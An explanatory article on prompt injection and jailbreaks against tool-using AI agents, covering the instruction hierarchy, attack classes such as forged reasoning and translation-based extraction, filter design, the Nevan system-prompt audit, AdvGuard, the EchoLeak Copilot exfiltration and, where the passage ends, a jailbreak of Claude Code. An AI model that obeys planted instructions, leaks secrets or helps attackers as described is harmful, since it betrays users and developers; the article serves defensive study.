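# Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking of Tool-Using AI Agents: Automated Filters and Red Teams

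## How prompt injection and jailbreaks misdirect agents

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets their own text into the input of a large language model, and the model acts on it against the instructions of the developer or the user. A jailbreak is a related attack in which a user argues, tricks or pesters a model into breaking limits that its developer set. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail account, a web browser or a code shell. Both attacks matter more for agents than for models that only write text for a person to read, because an agent that follows instructions on a hostile web page can send mail or run code.

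In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu, of the company Preamble, reported the weakness to OpenAI under the name "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" that September. It recalls SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Soon afterwards Perez and Ribeiro distinguished attacks meant to give the model a different goal from attacks meant to make it print its hidden instructions. In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead leave instructions in a web page or document for somebody else's assistant to fetch.

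OWASP, a software security foundation, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its risk list for language-model applications since 2023. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now both describe it as a problem to contain rather than solve. Planted instructions are also no longer rare on the web. One scan they cite found over 12,000 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, and Google found that malicious injections increased by 32% in the three months to February 2026.

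### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives an email assistant a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's input and that the user usually cannot see. The prompt states that the model serves one mailbox, may read and search messages and draft replies, and may send mail only after the user confirms. The user then asks for a summary of the day's mail.

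The model can only write text, so to read a mailbox it writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool (list messages) and its settings (today's date). An ordinary program around the model, the harness, recognises the line, runs the query and adds the answer, called the tool result, to the end of the text. The result might contain a newsletter, a delivery notice and a note from a colleague who needs the budget figures by Thursday. The harness then runs the model again on all the text so far. If only the first lines of the newsletter came back, the model might write another tool call to get the rest. Otherwise, it writes the summary.

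The colleague's note is a polite instruction that no attacker planted. A good assistant reports it to the user. An assistant that found the figures and tried to send them would have mistaken data for an order. Ordinary email includes many such instructions, so a developer cannot solve the problem by discarding every message that contains a request.

The format of the input makes the mistake possible. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the system prompt, the user's request, the model's earlier output and the tool results all reach the model as one continuous stream of tokens (words and fragments of words). Role tags, which are also tokens, divide the stream into segments for system, user, assistant and tool, with one more for private reasoning if the model reasons before it answers. Nothing in this design prevents text in the tool segment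 from influencing the model's next action, and nothing could, because the model couldn't summarise an email that had no influence on it.

### A ranking that models learn

Developers instead rank the segments and train the model to respect the ranks. This ranking is usually called the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI calls its version the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for model behaviour, uses it to resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction carries an authority level. From highest to lowest, the order is system, developer, user and tool, and a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher one. In the mail example, the developer's rule about confirmation outranks the user, and the newsletter has no authority.

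Wallace and colleagues borrowed the idea from operating systems. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, where code can access everything. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposed the same for models. The analogy is good but limited, because a processor blocks forbidden operations whatever the program contains. A language model has no component that does this, only a tendency, acquired in training, to give some segments more weight than others. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, accordingly call role labels conventions and the hierarchy a training objective. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), some of this tendency arises unintentionally from the conversations in ordinary training data, in which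 replies nearly always obey the system prompt.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones. Each exercise is a short conversation in which a higher-ranked role sets an easy rule, such as to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message tries to get the model to break it. A small program checks whether the reply kept the rule, and the training rewards replies that did. The rules are deliberately easy because a model that fails on a complicated rule may simply have been unable to follow it, so the failure would not show whether it respects the ranking. A program also grades more reliably than a second language model, which makes errors of its own. The exercises have to penalize a model that learns to refuse everything, because blanket refusal is an easy way to look safe.

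After this training, an internal version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 on OpenAI's test of conflicts between system and user, up from 0.84. Its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. A preference score for its general answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40, though OpenAI lists that figure under the heading of no regressions. Published training methods also distinguish fewer levels of authority than the policies they are meant to enforce. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced a five-level method and found no earlier one that trained more than three or four levels, while Damianakis and Psounis needed six tiers to summarise what vendors' documents ask for.

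Ye and colleagues studied how models represent roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a given token. The passages were identical, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that the style of the text affected the probe's ratings more than the tags did. The probe rated the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags.

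The same pattern appeared in other models, so the evidence does not rest on the gardening chat alone. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with confusion about roles, from 2% where the probe showed the least to 70% where it showed the most. This correlation does not rule out other causes, but it fits the view that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

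### Who writes the text, and whose wishes it defeats

The attacks differ in who writes the text and whose wishes it violates. In a jailbreak, the user writes text to get around limits that the developer set, typically the model's trained refusal to help with something harmful. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker also writes into the conversation itself, but aims to override the developer's instructions, such as the system prompt of a shop's support bot. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or some other tool result. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, which violates both the user's and the developer's wishes.

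Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, but papers disagree on how. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, the override of a trusted instruction. Under these definitions, neither category contains the other. A user who gets a translation tool to write code has performed an injection but not a jailbreak. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues instead treat jailbreaking as the subset of injection that elicits harmful output. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which definitions each uses.

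Successful attacks have two main outcomes. One is system prompt disclosure, in which the model reveals all or part of its hidden instructions, as when the mail assistant prints them at the foot of the summary. The other is scope departure, in which the agent does something its developer or user did not permit, such as forwarding the delivery notice to a stranger. Perez and Ribeiro drew roughly the same distinction in 2022. Scope departure can look harmless. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues illustrate injection with a model that should summarise a book but writes a cheesecake recipe. Disclosure can look harmless too, and the prompt often holds little of value, but OWASP warns that developers do leave passwords and access keys in system prompts.

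These definitions are hard to apply when a user pastes a contractor's report into the chat for a summary and the report contains instructions that somebody planted. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues classify attacks by channel, so this one would be direct, because it arrives in the user's message. In their survey, Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the retrieved data. They call an injection direct when the attacker's text x is in u and indirect when it is in d. Here x is in u, so the attack is direct under their formal definition too. However, in their threat model the direct attacker acts as the user, whereas here the user is under attack. They also give text quoted inside a user's message no authority, the same as a web page.

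The pasted report is clearly an indirect injection if we classify attacks by who wrote the words and what the user wants, because a third party's words defeat the user's purpose. This classification seems better, if only because measures against misbehaving users would otherwise fall on the victim. But it does not help the model much. The pasted report correctly carries the user's role tag, so to act well the model must work out from the writing alone where the user's own words stop.

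OpenAI's first Model Spec, as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, said that instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs are by default "treated as information rather than instructions to follow". But people do not always put quotation marks around what they paste, and sometimes they want the assistant to follow it, as when they paste a checklist and ask the assistant to work through it. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) relays a finding from Anthropic that training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in pasted text. Those versions may have learned more about where injections usually appear than about what an injection is. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the handling of pasted text in user messages as one way that model differs from its predecessor.

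### The weaknesses that attacks exploit

An attacker can keep the same request and change almost everything around it, and attack classes differ in what they change. In a false claim of authority, the attacker claims in plain prose to be the developer, the user or someone else entitled to give orders. This works because the model cannot check the writer's identity against anything outside the text. An attacker can also imitate the conversation's structure by copying the format of role tags, earlier turns or tool results, so that the model gives the forged text the authority it was trained to give that format.

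Attackers can also imitate the model's own reasoning. Models that reason before they answer generally act on their conclusions without re-examining them, and they treat text that resembles their reasoning the same way. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models from 2025, on which standard jailbreaks had succeeded only 0 to 4% of the time. Forged reasoning raised the average to about 60% on a set of 313 harmful requests. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers had another model rephrase the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. These two results are hard to explain if the models were weighing the argument. In a separate test with an agent that had a code shell and a web page to summarise, ordinary injections mostly failed, but forged reasoning succeeded 56 to 70% of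 the time.

Disguised wording works because a model can understand text in an unusual spelling, encoding or language, while its safety training and the detectors around it cover mostly plain English. Social pressure, such as urgency, guilt, flattery or a sense of obligation, exploits both the habits the model absorbed from human writing and the helpfulness its makers trained into it. Attackers can also present the exchange as fiction, a game, a test or some special mode. Models learn their limits in the role of an ordinary assistant and follow them less reliably when the setting seems different.

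Researchers group these attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis classify authority claims as social pressure and forged reasoning as structure, and they add two classes, one for manipulating the instruction itself and one for dictating the form of the reply. Attackers often combine classes. Among 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks, the median template used two of the six classes in this scheme, and 38% used only one.

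### Where filters sit

Besides the trained ranking, another defence is a filter, an automated detector that is separate from the agent's main task and flags or blocks suspect material. A filter can be a small trained classifier, a second language model that answers a single question, or a fixed rule. Some research detectors examine the model's internal activity instead of the text. How much a filter can catch depends heavily on where the developer puts it.

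The mail assistant has four natural places for a filter. An input filter checks what the user types before it reaches the model. It can catch jailbreaks and direct injections, but it is useless against a planted mail, which arrives later by another route. A filter on tool results covers that route by checking messages after the harness fetches them and before the model processes them. Disguised wording is particularly hard for this filter to catch, because it is often a smaller model than the one it protects and may not understand text that the larger model does. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. It could block a summary that repeats the system prompt word for word, but a paraphrase or translation would be harder to match. An action filter checks each tool call before the harness runs it. The simplest kind is a rule that no mail leaves without the user's confirmation,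 which works however persuasive the planted text was. However, somebody has to know in advance which actions are acceptable, and users tire of confirming things. Large developers combine these filters. In the *AUTOPI* paper, Damianakis and Psounis describe resistance trained into the model as the base layer, with classifiers, policy checks and user confirmations on top.

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the filter acts. The detection rate is the share of attacks the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate usually determines whether a filter is usable. Suppose ten out of 10,000 messages carry planted instructions. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags nine attacks and about a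 hundred harmless messages, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. If the developer raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1%, false alarms drop to about ten, but detection might drop to 60%, letting four attacks through instead of one.

Anthropic has temporarily accepted more false alarms from its safeguards against cyber misuse in order to miss fewer attacks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model, the company explains that these safeguards run with a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works to lower the classifiers' false-positive rate.

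### Red teams, and what a success rate measures

Developers pay people to attack their systems to learn how well the defenses work. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Human red-teamers read the agent's replies, guess why an attempt failed and try something else. This makes them good at finding attacks that nobody has catalogued, but they are slow and expensive. An automated red-teamer is a program, usually a language model, that writes an attack, observes the result and tries again, hundreds of times per target if necessary.

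In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis sort automated red-teamers into three families. Some use reinforcement learning, with a reward for each successful attack, and need a resource-intensive training phase first. Others put a language model or a search procedure in a loop with the target and improve one attack at a time. A third group builds a library of strategies and reuses it on new targets. A red-teamer rewarded only for success tends to settle on a few tricks that work. Developers reuse successful attacks as training data, so the next model learns to resist those tricks and perhaps not much else.

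Red-teamers, whether human or automated, are adaptive attackers, meaning that they change their attacks in response to the defence. A fixed test set replays the same attacks each time. It takes few resources to run and makes comparisons easy, but it can make a defence look stronger than it is if the defence has in effect memorised those attacks.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which can refer to either of two fractions. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Each scenario pairs a particular task with a particular attacker's goal. The rate per scenario can rise but not fall as the attacker makes more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts, often written as k.

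An attacker's success rate can be much higher over many attempts than over one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan for that model, released in late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for p = 4.7% is about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The measured rate rises much more slowly, presumably because some scenarios give way early while others withstand every attack, and failed attempts on the same scenario tend to fail for the same reason. So nobody can safely calculate either the single-attempt rate or the many-attempt rate from the other.

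Attack success rates also depend on the setting and the scoring rules. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the later Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. Some benchmarks count an attack as successful once the agent takes the forbidden action, while others also require the agent to hide the action from the user, which lowers the rate for the same behaviour.

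The most relevant success rate depends on the attacker. If an attacker can probe one company's agent repeatedly without being noticed, the scenario rate at a high k describes the threat. The rate per attempt is more relevant for an attacker who sends one email to one assistant, since they get a single try and a failure may expose them. A planted web page combines the two cases. Each agent that visits gives the attacker one try, so even a low rate per attempt yields victims if enough agents visit.

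## Keeping system prompts secret: an audit of 363 models

System prompt disclosure is easier to measure than scope departure, because a reply either contains the hidden text or does not. How much a disclosure matters depends on what the developer put in the prompt.

A simple chatbot may need only a paragraph of instructions, but an agent's system prompt also has to describe its tools and the rules for using them. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists identity, safety constraints and operational rules among the usual contents. In November 2026 a hacker known as Pliny posted what appeared to be the full system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a little over two hours after the company released the model Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the prompt's length at 953,659 characters, about the length of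 two novels. Descriptions of 128 tools took up roughly a third of it. The system prompt Anthropic itself published for the model that day had only 31,881 characters.

Some companies treat these instructions as trade secrets, since a competitor who reads them can copy the result of months of trial and error. Copies spread once a prompt leaks, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that hold the prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. They also cite a study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, 92.2% of which were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

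Credentials, which some developers leave in system prompts despite the warnings in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, are a worse thing to lose. Anyone who extracts a working key can use it until somebody revokes it. (Users' private data is mostly a separate problem, because it sits in the mail and files that an agent reads.)

A leaked prompt can also help with a later attack. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) notes that some agents' prompts contain hidden defensive instructions, or secret tokens that help the developer detect injections. An attacker who has read these knows what to avoid. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker learns that the prompt forbids external links and code execution, then writes an injection that targets those rules.

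### The Nevan audit

In an audit called Nevan, published in November 2026, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues measured how many models could keep such a secret. They took the text models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and fixed their list on 6 October. After they removed duplicates, it had 363 models, from the largest companies' newest to small ones tuned for role-play. The earlier studies they compare theirs with each covered between two and ten models.

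Every model received the same system prompt. It contained a random code of 16 letters and digits, with instructions never to confirm or deny guesses or reveal the code in any form, explicitly including translation, poetry, riddles and games. An attack counted as a success, which the researchers call a capture, only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

The attacker was OpenCode, a coding agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A researcher steered it through a chat. The agent could reach the targets only through the researchers' program, which inserted the system prompt, checked each reply for the code and blanked the code out before the agent saw the reply. Otherwise, because all the models were given the same code to protect, an agent that had seen it once could have put it into a later conversation and produced a false success.

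The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 50 answered its messages but never disclosed the code, and the researchers list these as pending. They discarded the remaining 17 because they could not test them with text, for example because a model produced only audio or was no longer available. Without those 17, the share that disclosed the code is 86%. The agent also got the code from four models released after the list was fixed, for a total of 300.

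The audit captured the system prompt from most models early. The first technique, which asked for a translation into French, accounted for 116 captures, even though the system prompt explicitly forbade translation. Other techniques that the researchers count as ready-made brought the total to 234. Techniques the agent found in the research literature added two more, and the agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. In the next phase, the researcher directed the agent at the remaining models. This phase took about 2,700 conversations by the audit's own tally and produced one capture.

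The most successful requests gave the model a routine task, such as translating, rewording or reformatting its own instructions, instead of asking for the secret code directly. A model trained to refuse disclosure then has to detect that completing the task would reveal the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also powered the attacker, was among the models that failed to detect this.

Of the 300 captures, 170 (57%) involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. These figures are weak evidence of which languages work best, because a model left the queue as soon as it disclosed the code, so the techniques tried first were used on the easiest models. The agent happened to try French first, and it used the 32 other successful languages mostly on models that had resisted French. A fair comparison would try every language on every model, which the researchers did not do.

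Sahu and colleagues found the same weakness with a different method. They wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets and kept the 46 that all seven of their test models protected when asked directly. Then they asked for the same instructions in various encodings and file formats. With one common file format, the models disclosed protected content for 50% to 96% of the prompts, depending on the model. Ciphers and symbol alphabets were mostly much less effective. This suggests that the models treated the request as an ordinary formatting task, rather than simply failing to read a disguised one.

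### What one capture proves

A capture shows that in at least one conversation the model followed a user's request over an explicit order in its system prompt. Even one failure may be too many for a developer who relies on that order. But the researchers did not systematically repeat their attempts or report confidence intervals, so a capture does not show how often the model would do it again.

The code was also a random string with no meaning. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might guard credit card numbers more carefully, so capturing the code does not establish that the model would leak those too. It also does not show that the model would write harmful content on request, or that another model from the same company would fail. The audit tested models on their own, without the tools and filters of a finished product.

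The evidence from the 50 models that kept the code is weaker still, because they withstood only one attacker's techniques and another attacker might have better ones. The exact-match rule also hides some failures, since it counted a reply that disclosed half the code, or all of it in altered form, as a success for the model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro leaked part of the code, and its responses differed in ways that could help an attacker reconstruct the rest, but it remains in the pending group.

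About half of the models that kept the code secret are from OpenAI, including every version of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in the catalogue. Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed the code but Opus 5 and 5.5 did not, and Gemini 3.5 Flash disclosed it but 3.6 Flash did not. Training in the instruction hierarchy may explain some of this, though the audit was not designed to find causes. The improvement does not look steady, since GPT-5 kept the code secret but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all disclosed it. Some of these differences could be luck, because the audit was a single campaign with unequal numbers of attempts.

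### AdvGuard, a filter for extraction attempts

A developer who cannot rely on a model's training to keep the system prompt secret can put a filter in front of the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a filter built only to stop this kind of attack. It reads the user's queries but not the model's replies or the system prompt, so it works with any model. Its designers reasoned that someone who extracts a prompt piece by piece keeps asking variations of the same questions, so the similarity between the questions reveals the attack even if each one looks innocent.

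AdvGuard first scores each query separately. A small language model, fine-tuned on known extraction attempts, estimates the query's risk from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8. This check is the only protection early in a session.

The filter then compares each query it has let through with the earlier ones in the same session. It converts queries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two queries is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is close to 1 when the meanings are close. AdvGuard links the new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set by measuring how similar 10,000 harmless queries were to one another. Rewordings of one question therefore form a growing cluster, whose score is the sum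 of the similarities along its links. Once a cluster contains 30 queries, AdvGuard uses Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, to check whether its score is unusually high.

An innocent user can get a high score, for example by repeatedly revising the same cover letter, so the last stage considers the cluster's shape as well as its total. Four links with a similarity of 0.8 add up to 3.2 whether they form a chain, where each query resembles the one before it, or a star, where all the later queries resemble a single early one. To make this difference clearer, AdvGuard redraws the cluster with a point for every link and joins two points if their links share a query. A chain is still a chain when redrawn, but every point in a redrawn star connects to every other. A graph neural network, a classifier that works on such diagrams, then determines whether the pattern looks like extraction.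 If it does, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published attack programs into harmless traffic at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard's detection rate (recall) was between 91.14% and 100%, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. Two general-purpose filters caught only about 35% and 71% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. When the harmless traffic consisted of real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard's single-query score caught 69% of attacks without the later stages, while the full system caught 100%. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average, and about 99 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1%, a delay few users would notice.

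The researchers also left each attack program out of the training data in turn and tested the graph classifier on the one it had not seen. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. The small loss is not very surprising, because the classifier sees only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of a query, so a new program that rewords its questions in the usual way produces a familiar pattern of links. The test therefore shows that AdvGuard does not depend on the phrasing of known attacks, but not how it handles an attacker who does not work by rewording.

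In a harder test, the researchers put AdvGuard and several other defences between the target and two attack programs that adapt to the responses they get. The table gives the range of results across four target models and both attackers.

| Defence | How it works | Whole prompt appears in the attacker's reconstruction | Reconstruction is identical to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74–98% | 73–95% |
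| Sandwich | Puts protective instructions before and after the user's query | 37–95% | 22–93% |
| Output filter | Removes prompt text from replies | 9–33% | 0–19% |
| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a version that is harder to extract | 1–14% | 0–4% |
| PromptKeeper | Tests replies for leakage and regenerates suspect ones with a dummy prompt | 0–3% | 0–1% |
| AdvGuard | Screens queries | 1–9% | 0–1% |

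PromptKeeper did slightly better than AdvGuard on these two measures, so AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs access only to the queries. The targets were small or old models, the oldest being GPT-2 from 2019, so the results give little evidence of how much any of these defences would help a model that already resists most attempts.

### Where AdvGuard would not help

Nayan and colleagues exclude several attacks from the start. AdvGuard keeps a separate record for each session, so it cannot connect the queries of people who divide an extraction among several accounts. Like any input filter, it also misses instructions planted in tool results. The researchers respond to the first problem by arguing that attackers who spread their queries across accounts, or vary them widely, need more queries to make the same progress. This seems right for an extraction that takes dozens of steps.

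At least 272 of the 300 Nevan captures took a single message, and none took more than five. AdvGuard starts comparing related queries only at 30, so only its single-query score would have been active against these attacks. The later stages would matter only if an attacker failed repeatedly in one session. The single-query score caught at least 95% of attempts in a separate test on five collections of attack prompts, and it might do well on Nevan's too, since many refer openly to the model's instructions. But all the prompts in AdvGuard's evaluation were in English, and more than half of the Nevan captures involved another language.

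In the tests, one query in ten was an attack. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so most of AdvGuard's alarms would be false at the highest measured false-positive rate.

### Is rare disclosure good enough?

Disclosure may be a manageable problem. About 2,700 conversations with the most resistant models yielded a single code. Filters cut successful extraction from most attempts to a few per cent, at least on older models. Sahu and colleagues also reduced disclosure by having a reasoning model rewrite each loose request for confidentiality as explicit rules that override any formatting instruction. For the file format mentioned above, this cut disclosure from 50–96% of prompts to 4–63%. A developer who combined a resistant model, filters and a rewritten prompt could expect most casual attackers to give up.

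OWASP takes the opposite view and advises developers to treat a system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control. One reason is that some secrets, such as passwords, need to leak only once. A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if thousands of people can try, because anyone who succeeds can post the secret for everyone else. Although Claude Fable 5.1 kept its code throughout the Nevan audit, Pliny published the Claude Code prompt for its successor within hours of release. The two results are compatible because keeping one short code from a fairly weak automated attacker is a different task from keeping a novel-length document from an expert, and developers face both kinds of attacker.

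OWASP also argues that secrecy would achieve little even if it worked. People who use an application for a while can infer most of its restrictions from what it refuses. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the prompt learns something harmless if the payment system enforces the limit. But if the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer can try to talk the chatbot into a larger transfer without having read it. Hiding the prompt changes little in either case, because the bank's security depends on the payment system.

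OWASP tells developers to keep credentials and permission structures in systems that the model cannot read directly, and to enforce access rights with ordinary, auditable code. It also recommends an independent check of the model's output and, where tasks need different levels of access, separate agents that each have only the access their task requires. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues give much the same advice based on their results.

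OWASP's position seems stronger for anything that would do serious damage if it leaked even once. For the rest, making disclosure rare is still worthwhile because it makes an agent's defences harder to study. A trade secret that competitors get six months late may also have lost much of its value, particularly when prompts change quickly. According to 凤凰网, the leaked prompt was nearly eight times as long as the Claude Fable 5 prompt that leaked five months earlier.

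Hidden information other than the system prompt is also worth protecting. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its risk list in September, which renames the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to any hidden operational information, according to the security company Invicti. In a red-team exercise described in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), a chatbot for customer support kept its system prompt secret and would not answer when testers asked about its workings directly. But when asked for raw data instead of prose, it disclosed its tool calls, the internal documents it had retrieved and the verdicts of its own safety classifier. El Yadini concluded that only an output filter would reliably stop this, because the assistant's instructions told it to judge the question, but nothing checked what it sent back.

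## Two incidents: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code

An assistant that reads a company's mail and files can give away much more than the support assistant in El Yadini's exercise, which revealed information about its own workings. In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have extracted confidential company documents by sending an employee one email. This attack was an indirect prompt injection, and as far as anyone knows, only researchers ever carried it out. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used a jailbreak to get Claude Code to help them break into real organisations, and that some of the break-ins had succeeded.

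### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security startup Aim Security, found the Copilot flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the group spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Aim's disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), mentions several chains of weaknesses that led to the same result.

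When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches the mail and files that the user is allowed to open and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Copilot, describes an attacker who has no account at the target company and can only send mail to an employee. If one of the employee's later questions leads Copilot to retrieve that mail, the model receives the attacker's instructions in the same stream of text as the company's documents. The model then writes confidential details into its answer in a form that makes the employee's app send them to the attacker's server as soon as it displays the answer. The employee sees what looks like a broken link or image, and the answer does not mention the mail that caused it.

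Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the mail or follow a link. The victim does have to use Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's account, nothing happens until the employee asks it a question, a condition easily met in an office where people use the assistant every day. Goldman's article relays a simpler account from Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, in which Copilot scans mail in the background.

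The data at risk included everything Copilot could reach. Cybersecurity Dive lists chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage services. Gruss told the publication that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed.

Aim's attack got past three of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier checked incoming content for "cross-prompt injection attempts", the company's term for indirect injections. An output filter removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. The page that displayed the answers also had a content security policy, which allowed the browser to load content only from a list of approved addresses.

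Layered safeguards give less protection against an attacker who studies them than their individual block rates suggest. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through, but this assumes that attackers don't adapt their emails to the defences. Aim's researchers found a way past each safeguard and combined them, and an email built this way is likely to keep working until somebody repairs one of the layers. The layers still made the attack harder, since it took specialists months of work and would have failed if any of the three had held.

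Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss considered very slow for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to its novelty, since Aim had to help find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further weaknesses in May and then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish.

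Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave companies options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. This would stop an attacker's email from reaching the model, but it would also prevent Copilot from summarising a customer's emailed complaint.

There is no evidence that EchoLeak harmed anyone. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and Gruss said there was no sign that anyone had been a target. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which measures how bad an attack could have been. The score came from Aim, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to steal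 data from a production system, but the only known theft was Aim's own demonstration. The case was "real-world" in that it involved a real product with its normal defences switched on.

EchoLeak was also less new than some of the coverage suggested. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. All of them depend on what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these cannot leak data in this way, however its model behaves. Gruss traced the flaw to a more basic cause, which is that agents process trusted and untrusted text together. He expected a lasting solution to need either models that separate instructions from data more reliably or mandatory controls in the applications around them.

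Microsoft has since worked on all three parts of the trifecta to some degree. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed its defences as techniques that mark untrusted text for the model, a detector called Prompt Shields, controls on data access, requests for the user's consent, and fixed rules that block known ways of getting data out. A year later, Microsoft (2026) announced a mail filter that detects messages written to manipulate AI assistants. On certain plans, it quarantines those detected with the highest confidence by default. Quarantined messages never reach the assistant, but the filter is a classifier, like the one EchoLeak's email was written to evade.

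### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

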